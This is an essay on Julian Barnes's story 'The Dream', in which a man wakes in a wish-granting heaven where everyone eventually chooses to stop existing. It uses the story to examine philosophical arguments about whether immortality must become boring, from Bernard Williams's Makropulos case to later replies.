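# Julian Barnes's "The Dream": a heaven that grants every wish, and why everyone in it chooses to die

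## The story and the rules of its heaven

*The Dream* is the last chapter of *A History of the World in 10½ Chapters*, a 1989 work of fiction by the English novelist Julian Barnes. The narrator, an ordinary Englishman who likes football and a cooked breakfast, wakes up in a heaven where people get what they want. He learns that everyone there eventually chooses to stop existing, and as the chapter ends he is about to start deciding whether to do the same. The chapter is under thirty pages long and mostly comic. It also works as a thought experiment about whether a person who could have anything, for as long as he liked, would go on wanting to live, a question philosophers have argued over separately.

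The book consists of loosely linked stories that run from Noah's Ark to the afterlife. A woodworm who stowed away on the Ark narrates the first. In later chapters, terrorists hijack a cruise ship, a sixteenth-century French court tries woodworm for eating through the leg of a bishop's throne, Géricault paints a masterpiece of a shipwreck, and an astronaut searches for the Ark on Mount Ararat. The half-chapter of the title is an essay on love in something close to Barnes's own voice. Reviewers were unsure whether to call the book a novel. The New York Review of Books called it "a novel in deep disguise", while D. J. Taylor, in *A newfangled and funny romp* (1989), thought it was not a novel by the stricter definitions.

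The last chapter is more closely tied to the others than it first appears. Brian Finney points out in *A Worm's Eye View of History* (1999) that the narrator's pastimes in heaven (cruises, mountaineering, exploring a jungle, watching a court case, trying to paint) match the earlier chapters almost item by item. The chapter can also stand alone, and John Carey reprinted part of it as "Having What You Want" in *The Faber Book of Utopias* (1999).

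### What happens

The narrator wakes in his own bed, and a uniformed woman named Brigitta brings him the best breakfast of his life. The grapefruit is pink and already free of its membranes. A little strainer hangs from the teapot's spout on silver chains, a luxury he once saw in a Paris café and disapproved of. He stays in bed all day and has the same breakfast for lunch and dinner.

On the second day he goes shopping in a motorised trolley that swerves by itself whenever he tries to crash it. He buys three thousand packets of a biscuit that is half currants, as he always thought biscuits should be. The newspaper reports that his team, Leicester City, have won the FA Cup. The real club had never won it when Barnes wrote the chapter. It first did so in 2021, as Ivana Zečević notes in *Irony as a Feature of Postmodernism in the Prose of Julian Barnes* (2024). After that the news in the story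 is always good. Scientists find a cure for cancer, governments get rid of their nuclear weapons, and the narrator's party wins every election until the opposition gives up and joins it.

He plays golf on a perfect course and scores twenty shots better than his previous best. He propositions Brigitta, who agrees warmly but mentions her weak heart, her job and the man she loves, and he talks himself out of it. He realises only the next morning that she had turned him down. A stranger gets into his bed that night instead, and sex becomes part of his daily routine.

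The narrator also wants somebody to judge him, or as he puts it, "I wanted my life looked at." Brigitta says this is a very popular request. He goes to a grand building with marble stairs, where a kindly old man has read the record of everything he ever did, thought, said and felt. His verdict is "You're OK." The narrator waits for more, but the old man is already reaching for the next file. Brigitta tells the narrator afterwards that most people find it a bit disappointing.

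Then he starts meeting famous people, first film stars and footballers, later Shakespeare, Stalin and Queen Victoria. He meets Noah, though they share no language. He hides behind some bushes to watch Hitler walk past, because he would not want to shake Hitler's hand.

Around this time he starts to worry. He worries about his health, his hairline and his bank balance, although he has no bank, and when those worries fade he worries about having had them. Brigitta refers him to Margaret, a brisk woman in a smart suit whom he can see only by appointment. He has realized that his golf must one day stop improving. He starts with that, and over several interviews goes on to ask where God is, whether there is a Hell, and what became of the heaven people used to believe in. Margaret answers nearly everything he asks. She tells him that people in heaven can die if they want to, and that all of them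 eventually do.

He then spends centuries trying everything. He wins at every sport, drinks every beer, eats more kinds of animal than sailed on the Ark, argues about books and joins the people who sing in church. He insists that he enjoys it, but admits, "I was looking for a way out." Finally he asks Margaret for the transfer, which would turn him into someone who never tires of eternity. She explains why it has never worked, and adds that after a while, always getting what you want is very close to not getting it.

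The next day he plays one more round, has breakfast three times and watches his video of the Cup Final, "though it wasn't the same, knowing what happened". He goes to sleep meaning to start deciding in the morning. The chapter closes with the sentences that opened it. "I dreamt that I woke up," the narrator says, and he adds that it is the oldest dream there is and that he has just had it.

### The rules

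The narrator learns the rules of what Margaret calls the new Heavens, or New Heaven for short, from her answers and from what he sees for himself.

- People get what they want, not what they deserve. Margaret says that this was always the principle, and that staff have to correct newcomers who expect otherwise. A few are annoyed to find that nobody is suffering.
- God exists for those who want God. Churchgoers pray and give thanks much as the narrator plays golf, in some very nice churches that the management has built for them.
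- Hell is a theme park. Out-of-work actors push other out-of-work actors into vats marked "Boiling Oil", because a good scare is all that people want from Hell nowadays.
- No crime keeps anyone out. Hitler is there, and the narrator later spots him on the Ghost Train with his arm round a girl. Margaret will not say what he does all day, since the staff respect people's privacy.
- Misfortune is available on request. People ask for bad weather, for pain, even for surgery, though the staff allow an operation only to those who really insist.
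- Anyone may die off, which is the story's term for ceasing to exist. It takes no act and no application. A person who wants it for long enough simply dies.

The management grants almost every wish, and the few small exceptions don't trouble the narrator. Brigitta does not sleep with him, and when he asks to meet Jesus, the staff say that they "weren't sure about that".

Margaret calls the system "democratic" and explains, "We don't impose Heaven on people any more." The system she describes is closer to good customer service than to voting. The staff find out what each person wants, including whether he wants a heaven at all, and supply it. The inhabitants elect nobody, and the narrator has no idea who is in charge. He had supposed that there either was a God or wasn't, and that he would find out which after death, but Margaret tells him that God's existence depends on him. When he asks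 who she and her colleagues are, she says that they are remarkably like him, and then adds, "Perhaps we are you."

Old Heaven was the place of worship that believers had always expected. Whether its people had bodies depended on their sect. It declined because most people preferred the new Heavens when they opened. Margaret first says that it "sort of closed down", then explains that the constitution requires it to stay open for as long as any Old Heavener wants it, and a few still do. They no longer receive visitors, because people from New Heaven used to point at them and ask silly questions. They stopped speaking to anyone but each other, and then they began to die off.

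### A satire, or a claim about everyone

Much of this is satire on the wants of a rich consumer society. The narrator's brother-in-law once came back from Florida saying that when he died he would sooner go shopping in America than go to Heaven, and by his second morning the narrator sees the point. Margaret observes that people's requests don't vary much, and that dreams of Heaven "used to be a lot more ambitious". Finney calls the place "a collective projection of the twentieth century psyche" and wonders why the narrator makes such banal choices when he has no limits. Zečević, borrowing another critic's phrase, calls it a "grossly materialistic Heaven". On this reading, the narrator tires of Heaven because he asked for pleasures like golf and shopping, so the chapter need not alarm readers with better taste.

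The narrator draws a much wider conclusion. Heaven is a perfect idea, he tells Margaret, "but not for us. Not given the way we are." Several critics have read the chapter in a similar way. Taylor thought it demonstrated "the eventual tedium of continuous bliss" and showed the whole book to be old-fashioned humanism, presumably meaning that the book taught a general lesson about human nature. Despite the materialism, Zečević also finds the final irony in human nature, since people pursue an ideal existence that does not suit them.

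Finney holds both views, but his version of the wider one is peculiar. Throughout the book, people sort others into the clean and the unclean, from Noah's animals to the Jewish refugees whom one country after another turned away in 1939. Finney argues that the sorting stops only in heaven, and that human beings cannot stand this because they need someone to exclude in order to know who they are. This is an ingenious way to tie the chapter to the rest of the book, but the chapter gives it little support. The narrator complains about running out of golf and footballers but never about a lack of enemies. The sorting has not really stopped either, since visitors treated the Old Heaveners as a freak show.

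The better evidence for the wider reading is that the Old Heaveners, who asked for an eternity with God, also die off, though later than people like the narrator. If vulgar tastes were the only problem, they should have been safe. But Margaret says they began to die off after they had isolated themselves from everyone else, so loneliness may have contributed as much as eternity did.

The repeated sentences at the end complicate both readings. A living man may have dreamt the whole thing, or the story may be starting again with another perfect breakfast. The narrator complains to Margaret that he never dreams in New Heaven, and she asks what dreams would be for. This favours the first possibility, since a man who has just had a dream is probably not there, or not any longer. Barnes does not settle the matter. Finney compares it to an earlier chapter in which the reader cannot tell whether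 a woman is on an island and dreaming the men who visit her, or in a hospital and dreaming the island.

If it is all a dream, the satire is sharper, because every trolley and currant biscuit comes from one Englishman's head and the meagreness of the place is his own. But the story then loses its only evidence for a claim about human beings in general, since the sleeping man made up Margaret's knowledge of how other people fared over thousands of years. The thought experiment works either way, because readers can still ask themselves how long they would last.

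The frame also introduces a second general claim, about why people wish for heaven. Waking up after death is "the oldest dream of all", and when the narrator asks why people have such dreams, Margaret suggests that they can't get by without them. Zečević finds this optimistic, while Finney is less positive and describes such dreams as palliatives.

### Whether Barnes believes it

Readers have good reason not to take the narrator's verdict as Barnes's own. In an interview that Finney quotes, Barnes said his narrators were "meant to be touching in their aspirations", even if many of them turn out to be foolish or deluded. The memoir about death that he published nineteen years after the story is a better source for his own opinions.

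The story's satire reflects a view Barnes states directly in *Nothing to Be Frightened Of* (2008). He describes a "secular modern heaven of self-fulfilment", made up of the good job, property, foreign holidays, sexual exploits and visits to the gym, and considers it almost as much of a delusion as the heaven it replaced.

Barnes disagrees with his narrator about immortality. He fears death badly enough to wake up shouting, and says that he has "never desired oblivion". The promise of a new novel or a new friend is enough to revive his interest in life. So is the repeat of an old football match, which the man with the Leicester City video had stopped enjoying. His brother, a philosopher, says he can't imagine anything more welcome than extinction, but Barnes can imagine many things. He would like to live for two or three hundred years and then die when he chooses, which is more or less the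 story's rule for dying off. He would even give up writing if someone would get rid of death in exchange.

Barnes knows the argument that living forever would be boring, and he tries to console himself with it. He writes that this "me" would become tedious, to itself and to others, if it never stopped. He says the thought "may briefly convince", and it almost persuaded him for as long as he took to write the paragraph. Then he thinks of all the languages, instruments, careers and countries he could still try, and the people he could love, with tango and watercolours to fall back on afterwards.

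Barnes discusses at more length the view of the novelist Somerset Maugham, who thought ordinary people, with their little virtues and vices, were too small for anything as vast as eternal life. This is close to the narrator's "not for us". Barnes finds it more persuasive than the idea that God could never keep track of so many souls, but he immediately lists objections, including that people might improve, which is surely what a heaven is for.

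The same memoir also contains the opposite view. According to the Claremont Review of Books, Barnes thinks everlasting life would be excruciatingly tedious. But the review also complains that he is liable to disown any sentence in the book later on, which is a reason not to rely on his remark about tedium. His most consistent wish is to die only when he has had enough, and he doubts that would be any time soon.

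Barnes published the novel *Departure(s)* in January 2026, the month he turned eighty, and says it is his last book. Its reviewers describe a return to death more than to immortality. Frank Lawton's *Julian Barnes departs on his own terms* describes it as a book of leave-taking by a man whose blood cancer is manageable but will need treatment until he dies. The Spectator Australia reports that Barnes now calls himself "a little more accepting" of his own end, although the novel's narrator is also a novelist named Julian Barnes, and an unreliable one. His reason for stopping is the closest parallel to the heaven in "The Dream" (1989). WGBH's *Julian Barnes' playful new book is also his official departure* (2026) mentions his worry about repeating himself or going stale, and Margaret says much the same of the writers in her care, who "somehow know when they've done their best work" and then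 fade away.

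## Why the pleasures run out

The trouble in heaven starts with golf. In his first round, the narrator of *The Dream* scores 67, five under par. Over the following months and years he gets down to 59 and then to the low 50s. He begins to look ahead to the 40s, to 36 (two strokes a hole), to the 20s and finally to 18, the lowest possible score, with a hole in one every time. Each improvement takes off at least one stroke, so after that first round he can improve at most 49 times, however long he plays. He sees the problem after he tells his caddy that his game has "improved no end" and then thinks about the last two words.

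Margaret suggests that he could go round the golf course in 18 strokes every time, try other courses, or take up another sport and come back to golf. He replies that other courses have the same problem and he would use up other sports too. Centuries later he proves right, at least about himself. He goes round in 18 until the caddy's astonishment becomes routine, and gives up golf. He beats all the great tennis players on every surface, and gives up tennis. He flattens Rocky Marciano in the fourth round and gets the marathon record down to 28 minutes.

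The marathon is a harder case than golf because a time can keep falling for ever. A runner who took half a minute off the 28 minutes, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, would break the record infinitely often and never get below 27. But few people would want to stay alive for the later records. So the improvements have to be big enough to care about as well as endless.

The narrator reasons the same way about pleasures other than contests. The finest vintages "ran out too soon", and there are "only so many partners and so many ways". He meets the famous footballers, then the average ones, then the ones whose names he barely remembers. To avoid running out of footballers, he finally asks for the nasty, boring, violent players he never admired, but he runs out anyway.

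### From golf to everything

The philosopher William Lauinger, in *Eternity, Boredom, and One's Part-Whole-Reality Conception*, turns this into a general argument. He names it after Bernard Williams, Brian Ribeiro and Barnes, while admitting that he doesn't know whether Barnes accepts it. It has three steps:

1. Need for newness: a person with no new kinds of activity or experience ahead will inevitably become unbearably bored.
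2. Finite possibilities: only a finite number of kinds are open to any one person, even if the number is enormous.
3. Someone who lives for ever will therefore use them all up, and unbearable boredom will follow.

Rationing new experiences would not help. If there are only finitely many, one of them is the last, and endless time follows it. The narrator could refuse to meet the last footballer, but he would then be repeating old experiences anyway.

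Williams, an English moral philosopher, gave the argument its best-known form in a 1973 paper, "The Makropulos Case". He took his example from a play by Karel Čapek that Janáček made into an opera. Elina Makropulos's father, physician to a sixteenth-century emperor, tried out an elixir of life on her. By Williams's count she has been 42 for 300 years, and everything has become joyless to her. She refuses to take the elixir again, and dies. Williams thought she was bored because she had already had every sort of experience that could mean anything to a woman of her age and character. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) point out in *Immortality and Boredom* that she is 337 in the play, which would make her 37 in body.

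In Williams's terms, she has lost her categorical desires. Many desires are conditional on being alive. A patient may want painkillers for as long as she lives and still wish she were dead. A categorical desire, such as wanting to see her child grow up, gives her a reason to live. Pereira explains in *Is Immortality Desirable?* that such a desire can end because a person satisfies it or loses interest in it. Both happen in New Heaven. The narrator satisfies his ambition at golf, and after a few centuries of arguing about books he finds it "a pretty arid life". He could acquire new desires, but Williams also required that the person who goes on living remain recognisably himself.

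Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin call Elina's condition "content-boredom" and distinguish it from "motivation-boredom", in which a person still cares about things but keeps putting them off because there will always be time. Some philosophers think motivation-boredom is the real danger of living for ever. The narrator doesn't suffer from it: he learns canoeing, ballooning and surgery, and is still looking for things to do when he goes to Margaret for the last time.

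### Whether the possibilities are finite

The philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell, then publishing as Timothy Chappell, attacked the second step in a 2009 paper. Chappell asks whether climbing the same mountain twice is a repetition, and whether it matters if the route or the weather is the same. She asks the same about hearing an opera again with exactly the same cast, and thinks yes and no are equally good answers. Whether two events are of the same kind depends on how we describe them, so we can't assume that the number of kinds is finite.

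Lauinger gives the reply that Williams would probably have made. Elina has fallen in love with a great many men and is tired of it. Telling her that she has never fallen for a smooth, wealthy Australian would not help. Falling for one could be described as a new kind of experience, but the difference is too trivial to interest her. The narrator says much the same when Margaret offers him other golf courses.

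This reply is fair but incomplete, because it needs a test of which differences are trivial, and Williams doesn't provide one. If the test is whether a difference still interests the person, then he still has to prove that the interesting differences must run out. Lauinger suspends judgment on finite possibilities for now. Mikel Burley's *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) examines the dispute between Chappell and Williams and concludes that neither side has firm grounds.

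Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suspect that people who believe the possibilities are finite are misled by picturing a library with a large but fixed number of books. But people keep writing novels, and new diseases keep appearing for doctors to cure. They mention Wowbagger, an immortal in Douglas Adams's *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* books who relieves his boredom by insulting everyone in the universe in alphabetical order. He can never finish, because people will keep being born whose names start with letters he has already done. The narrator likewise mistakenly treats the supply of footballers as fixed. More will be born and will presumably reach heaven, so he can't have run out of them for good.

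But the narrator had stopped enjoying the footballers well before he ran out, so a fresh supply would hardly have helped. Gorman's version of the library, in *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, fits such cases better. The world may offer unlimited pursuits, but each person has a "personal library" of those they could come to care about, which may well be small. Gorman would like to share a grandmother's passion for opera, but says that willingness and repeated exposure may not be enough. The narrator tries singing and praying in church and finds that it "wasn't really my thing". Forgetting might make old interests new again, and he would certainly enjoy his video of the Cup Final more if he could forget the score. But Gorman worries that memory is selective. People forget ordinary days and remember their graduation, so the pursuits that once absorbed them most may be the last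 to become fresh.

Gorman also describes a goal with no fixed limit, unlike golf, where no round can beat 18. A painter can try to paint her best picture yet, and when she has done it she can try again. She can keep doing this forever, provided that she never paints a picture she knows is the best she could ever manage. Barnes's heaven doesn't meet this condition, because painters and writers there can tell when they have done their best work. Barnes doesn't say how they know, and a painter who didn't know would have a reason to carry on.

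### Whether repetition has to be boring

John Martin Fischer, an American philosopher who has argued against Williams since the 1990s, denies that pleasures must be new to satisfy. He accepts that some are "self-exhausting" and satisfy a person only so many times. Others are repeatable and stay satisfying however often a person has them, if they are suitably spaced and mixed. His examples are sex, fine meals, wine, music and art, and for himself, Bach's second partita for solo violin and the view of San Francisco from the Golden Gate Bridge. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also cite the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who said he still loved water after drinking it for sixty-two years.

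Fischer is right that enjoyment does not always require newness, and Margaret makes the same point in the story. She gets the narrator to admit that he has the same breakfast every morning and never tires of it, and advises him to think of golf in the same way. The breakfast stays good for thousands of years, so at least one pleasure is repeatable even in a story about the tedium of eternity.

Breakfast doesn't keep the narrator alive. Williams could say that wanting it is a conditional desire. A man who expects to be alive in the morning would like bacon and eggs, but he doesn't stay alive for them. Gorman reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that boredom depends on whether a person can find anything worthwhile to do, and that a pleasant activity need not seem worthwhile. Fischer disagrees. He imagines a comfortable life with good meals and beautiful music every week and great sex once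 a month, for ever. He grants that this life lacks love, friendship and achievement, but finds it implausible that someone living it would have no reason to prefer it to death.

This is the real disagreement, and the narrator's case doesn't settle it. He insists that he enjoyed "every bloody minute", and on what may be his last day he still has breakfast three times and sex once. Most of his pleasures are still pleasant but no longer give him a reason to go on, and Barnes never explains why.

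Ribeiro denies that any earthly pleasure is repeatable in Fischer's sense, and calls Fischer's view "dreadfully myopic". He argues that even an enjoyment lasting a billion years would not use up an instant of eternity. Lauinger objects that Ribeiro treats a pleasure as something that each use partly depletes. He points out that nobody looks at the Teton mountains in Wyoming and regrets having used up some of their power to please.

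Lauinger's observation is true but weak, since people might easily fail to notice in eighty years a loss that would matter in a billion. Ribeiro, however, gives no reason to believe in the tank. If every repetition takes away the same small amount of pleasure, the pleasure will eventually run out. But if it recovers completely between repetitions, the billionth can be as good as the first, and the length of eternity is irrelevant. Some pleasures recover better than others. That may be why the breakfast outlasts the video, since a man gets hungry again overnight but still remembers who won the Cup.

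The story doesn't really test Ribeiro's point, because everyone in New Heaven leaves after a finite time, the first of them after only a few hundred years. There is some everyday evidence against Barnes's picture of people tiring of life so early. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think three hundred years is far too short for everyone to lose interest in life, and they quote the philosopher Connie Rosati's remark that we all know people who find almost everything interesting.

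Lauinger agrees with Fischer about repeatable pleasures but thinks that choosing and spacing them is not enough. He cites the writer Andrew Solomon, who scheduled pleasures during a severe depression. Solomon still knew what he liked and how often to do it, but going to parties, seeing friends and having sex didn't work. Lauinger therefore adds that a person needs a healthy brain, a mind free of distorted beliefs about itself, and a conception of their place in reality as a whole. Christianity offers one such conception, in which the goal of life is unity with God. Camus offered another, in which people face a meaningless world honestly and live in defiance of it. Lauinger argues that an eternal life could be fulfilling for a person who had all this, though he is less confident about one on earth, where something is likely to break down over enough time.

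Lauinger uses "boredom" to cover joylessness and loss of purpose as well as tedium, so he assumes a good part of what he wants to show when he requires that the immortal person's mind and sense of purpose keep working well. Williams's question was whether they could keep working through so much repetition. Still, the addition fits the narrator, who has no idea who runs heaven or what he is doing there, and who gets only two words when he asks for a judgment on his whole life. It fits the Old Heaveners less well. They had a place in reality if anyone did, and they die off too, although their isolation may have contributed.

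Close relationships are an even more obvious gap. Lauinger counts friends and family among the inexhaustible goods, and Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin say it would be bizarre to announce that one had got everything there was to get out of friendship. The narrator falls in love "lots of times", but he mentions this in a list, after mountaineering and surgery. His wife never appears, and his closest friend in thousands of years is a member of staff.

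The narrator also has no one to help. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin separate desires for one's own experiences from desires directed at others, such as curing a disease, and doubt that desires directed at others would run out. In New Heaven, the narrator reads about the cure for cancer in the newspaper. The story gives very little evidence of how long a person would want to go on living with people to love and work that somebody needed.

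### Resting instead

Most of these replies try to find something that would stay interesting for ever. Hill's *In Defence of Inactivity* (2018) rejects this approach. Hill accuses Williams of assuming that people get bored unless something prevents it, much as Aristotle thought that moving objects stop unless something keeps pushing them. Williams had argued that a categorical desire is enough to make someone want to live, but it doesn't follow that a person without one will want to die.

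According to Hill, boredom comes from a mismatch between what a person wants and her situation, when she can see no way to bring them closer together. He distinguishes wanting to win the lottery from wanting to remain a millionaire. Winning ends the first desire, but the second can be satisfied continuously without going away. He calls the second a "stability desire". A person who had only stability desires, in a situation that stayed the same, could never be bored. In Hill's heaven, the blessed remain in the presence of God and want only to stay there.

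Many theologians prefer a heaven of constant progress, in which there is always more of God to discover. Hill replies that painting a wall does not become more worthwhile if the wall is infinitely large. If the blessed get ever closer to union with God but never reach it, their progress must get slower and slower, like that of the marathon runner shaving off fractions of a second. This reminds Hill of Tantalus. He also wonders why nobody worries that endless progress would be exhausting. If God can keep people from tiring of activity, he can just as easily keep them from being bored by rest.

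Margaret first suggests that the narrator go round in 18 every time, which amounts to advising him to have a stability desire. He says it doesn't work like that, and when she asks why not, he says, "It just doesn't." Her suggestion would work for a man who wanted to go on playing perfect golf, but the narrator wants to get better at it. Hill has shown that some possible people could live for ever without getting bored, which defeats the claim that boredom must come to everyone who does. He has not shown that restless people like the narrator could avoid it without first becoming very different. He also admits that a man whose only desire was to stare at a wall would escape boredom, though nobody would envy him.

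### Who lasts longest

Margaret tells the narrator that the first to die off are people a bit like him, who want an eternity of sex, beer, drugs and fast cars. He protests that he never takes drugs and has only seven cars. Worship kept some of the Old Heaveners going "for ages and ages". Nowadays lawyers last well, because they love going over their old cases and then everybody else's. Scholars last as long as anyone, reading all the books there are and arguing about them for millennia, but the people who write the books last less than half as long.

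The bottom of this ranking is awkward for Fischer, since sex and drink are among his standard examples of repeatable pleasures. He can answer that these people didn't space their pleasures properly, which is plausible for anyone who spends eternity driving fast cars. The top is awkward for Williams. If lack of newness were the whole explanation, the order should be nearly the reverse, because worshippers repeat themselves more than anyone, and writers, who make new things, ought to outlast scholars, who go over old ones.

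The order in which people choose to die makes more sense if it depends on whether their activities can be finished. A writer can finish her best book, as the narrator finished golf. A scholar who has read every book still has opponents, and he can't settle their disagreement by wishing. Worship can't be finished either. Barnes is also making fun of lawyers and critics, so the order is mainly a joke, and nothing outside the story confirms it. But it points to a cause of boredom that the three-step argument leaves out.

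### Missing things going wrong

Margaret explains that the people who ask for bad weather or pain "miss things going wrong". They have lost difficulty, and with it any doubt about how things will turn out. They are probably not looking for new experiences, since rain and pain are familiar to anyone who has lived on earth.

The narrator lost both novelty and difficulty when he got his golf score down to 18, so the two are easy to confuse. In his old life he enjoyed hacking round a municipal course with grass like coconut matting, though he was never much good. He had presumably seen every hole many times, but he never knew how he would play. Lauinger unintentionally provides a similar case. He argues that some pleasures are repeatable, citing veteran college basketball coaches who have won championships and seen every situation the game can produce. Some pleasures may be repeatable, but those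 coaches could still lose their next game.

The two losses would need different remedies. Someone short of novelty needs more kinds of things to do, while someone short of difficulty could go on playing the same game if the result were in doubt again. Heaven can supply rain and danger, but only by granting more wishes. The narrator gets into "all sorts of danger" and always escapes. When he complains that he never gets tired, Margaret says that tiredness can be arranged, and he bets that it would be pleasant. He never asks for a golf game that could go badly and matter, which might have helped. After a sleepless night he does slip back to a 67, twenty shots worse than his best, but his caddy reacts as if it were the narrator's finest round.

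## The two ways out: becoming someone else or ceasing to exist

On his last visit to Margaret, the narrator of *The Dream* has one idea left. He asks her whether, if people get what they want in heaven, he could want to be someone who never gets tired of eternity. He is rather pleased with this idea. She says he is welcome to try and that the transfer is "just a formality", but he knows at once that an objection will follow.

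Margaret tells the narrator that other people have tried becoming someone else and found it unbearable. She calls the problem a "logical difficulty", because "you can't become someone else without stopping being who you are". One of those who tried it, apparently a sportsman, said it was like changing from a runner into a perpetual motion machine, and that after a while you want to run again. They all asked to transfer back, and they all died off fairly soon afterwards, though she thinks a few might still be around if he would like to ask them about it. He takes her word for it, because he doesn't want to waste several millennia finding out.

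### Whether the transfer could work

Bernard Williams argued that a person can reasonably want an endless life only if it meets two conditions. The person who lives for ever must be me, and the life must suit the aims I have now, since those aims are my reason for wanting to go on. These conditions create a dilemma. If my character stays the same, I will eventually run out of things that matter to someone like me, as Elina Makropulos did. If it changes enough to keep me interested, the person who results may not be me, or may be me living a life I now have no reason to want.

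Most people in New Heaven keep the character they came with. Margaret says those who want an eternity of sex and fast cars are "stuck with being themselves". The alternative is the transfer, but she says that fails too.

Margaret's explanation doesn't hold together, because "someone else" can mean two things. If she means another person, the change kills the applicant and replaces him with a stranger, who has no obvious reason to want to become the applicant. If she means the same person with a very different character, the change is logically possible, and the people who couldn't bear it were still there to complain. Neither meaning accounts for both the logical difficulty and the complaints. She half admits this when she adds, "It's what we find, anyway." *Immortality and Meaning* gives four reasons to suspect that the debate about immortality still lacks a coherent basis, and the ambiguity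 of Margaret's "someone else" could be a fifth.

Margaret's evidence is also weaker than it sounds. The narrator wants to become someone who never tires of eternity. Anyone who changes and later wants to change back has tired of the new condition, so heaven didn't give him what the narrator wants. At most, Margaret has shown that the management can't make such a change, or has so far done it badly. Either would be surprising, since heaven can mend the narrator's corduroy trousers and make Leicester City win the Cup. The early deaths don't prove much either, because the people who apply for a transfer are presumably tired of heaven already. Margaret mentions nobody who asked for one in their first week.

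The runner's remark contains a better argument. A runner loves running, including the effort and the finishing line, while a perpetual motion machine merely doesn't stop. Perhaps heaven took away the runner's capacity to get tired but not his love of running, so he could no longer have what he loved. His unhappiness would be closer to missing something he loved than to boredom. If heaven took away the love of running as well, nobody would complain, but a runner deciding beforehand might well wonder what he was getting out of it. This is Williams's second condition, and it would be a problem even if nobody had ever asked for a transfer back.

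If the transfer worked, a man with the narrator's memories would go round the golf course in 18 strokes for ever and be perfectly happy. Whether the narrator should want this depends partly on what boredom is. It may be a contingent trait, like seasickness. A man who takes a pill for seasickness is still himself, and he takes it because he wants to go on the cruise, so the pill meets both of Williams's conditions. Williams would have rejected the comparison, because he thought boredom could be something like perception, an accurate sense of how little a person's surroundings now have to offer. On that view, the transfer is more like a pill that stops a man worrying about his leaking roof without repairing it.

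Someone bored by a dull job has surely noticed something about the job. But it is hard to say what the narrator has noticed about heaven that the scholars, still happily arguing after several millennia, have missed. They have the same heaven but a different temperament, which suggests that his temperament is at least part of the trouble.

Gorman takes a position between these, arguing that even the best version of Williams's argument leaves open that people with certain special psychological features could enjoy living for ever. It establishes only that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. In New Heaven nobody would need to bet. If such people are possible, a competent management could give the narrator these features on request, and he would only have to decide whether he minded having them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of power over one's own mind autopotency.

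He might mind less if the change came slowly. Few people at seventy want what they wanted at seven, yet hardly anyone regards growing up as a kind of death. As Gorman notes, critics often object that Williams demands more of an immortal life than anyone demands of an ordinary one. Over ten thousand years, a man could keep a few central desires, such as to be with his wife and to see Leicester City win, while nearly everything else about him changed. He could eventually lose even those desires without becoming someone else, if each stage of his life had enough in common with the next.

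The narrator may now care nothing for the person at the end of this chain, but I think the best reply to that worry is that he doesn't have to.

To go on living, he only needs a reason to want the next century each time one ends, not a reason to want all of eternity. New desires may not always arise before the old ones run out, but Williams's second condition is much easier to meet one century at a time.

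Nobody in the story tries this. Newcomers now are very attached to their own bodies and personalities, which Margaret thinks may be a phase. The only alternative she mentions is a single abrupt change.

### Dying off

The narrator learns about the other way out, dying off, by accident when he asks what became of the Old Heaveners. Anyone who wants to die off for long enough does, and they cannot come back. Margaret considers this death an improvement on the first, because people choose it.

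The waiting requirement protects people from dying because of a passing mood. But Margaret never says how long they must want to die, and over an eternity the protection is weaker than it looks. Suppose a man wakes up wanting to die one day in ten, at random, and heaven requires ten such days in a row. On average he will die after about thirty million years, even though he wanted to live on nine days out of ten. Real moods often last for days, so he would probably die sooner, and a longer requirement would only delay his death.

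The rule may also work too slowly. Hauskeller (2021), in *When Death Comes Too Late*, summarises Williams as holding that a greatly extended life would at some point bring indifference to the world and oneself, and that it would be better to die before then. But dying off requires a sustained wish to die, so people may have to live through the indifference they would be better off missing. Someone who became completely indifferent might not manage to want death either, and would remain in that state.

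### What "everyone" requires

Margaret doesn't think anyone gets stuck. When the narrator asks what percentage of people take up the option to die, she says "a hundred per cent, of course", over many thousands of years. This is partly a prediction, since the narrator and a few Old Heaveners are still there. Whether they will all leave depends on how a person's chance of leaving changes over time. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from the story.

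Suppose first that everyone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying off each year, however long they have been there. After 10,000 years, about 37 per cent would remain (0.9999^10,000). After 100,000 years, about 1 in 22,000 would remain, and the share would keep shrinking towards zero. Given unlimited time, a small constant chance is enough to empty heaven, even if no one grows wearier of it.

Now suppose that people settle in. Their chance of leaving is 1/4 in the first period, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on. The share remaining after each period is:

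- first: 3/4
- second: 3/4 × 8/9 = 2/3
- third: 2/3 × 15/16 = 5/8

After nine periods 55 per cent remain, and after ninety-nine, 50.5 per cent. The share approaches a half but never falls below it. So half the inhabitants stay for ever, although each has some chance of leaving in every period.

A falling chance of leaving isn't always enough to keep people in heaven. If the chances were 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the shares remaining would also be 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and heaven would still empty. This happens whenever the sum of the chances grows without limit, as it does here. If the chances were instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum would never reach 0.65, and some people would stay forever.

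Only a few Old Heaveners are left, so Margaret's records rule out the possibility that half of them stay, but not that a tiny minority does. She says the numbers are diminishing all the time, but they would diminish for a very long time either way.

Even if she is right that everyone eventually chooses to die, it wouldn't follow that the life was bad. Someone who decides to leave is judging the time still to come, and ten thousand good years are no worse because the next one would have nothing in it.

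It also wouldn't follow that leaving was a mistake. In Hauskeller's summary, Williams counted death as an evil if it comes when a person still has something to live for, and a person with nothing left to live for loses nothing of that kind. The best reason to hesitate is that dying off is final. A man who leaves will never find out whether he would have become interested in something again, and he could have stayed another thousand years without losing the chance to leave. Margaret's hundred per cent is also less impressive because people in heaven have endless chances to leave and none to return.

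### The door in *The Good Place*

The American television comedy *The Good Place*, which ended in January 2020, has a more cheerful version of the same exit. In the next-to-last episode, four dead people and a reformed demon called Michael reach paradise. According to The Good Place Wiki's *Chapter 51*, the residents have done everything and turned into "happiness zombies", and the ancient philosopher Hypatia can't remember the word "philosopher". The committee in charge has run out of ideas, apart from things like music you can eat and giant mini doughnuts, so it tricks Michael into taking over and resigns.

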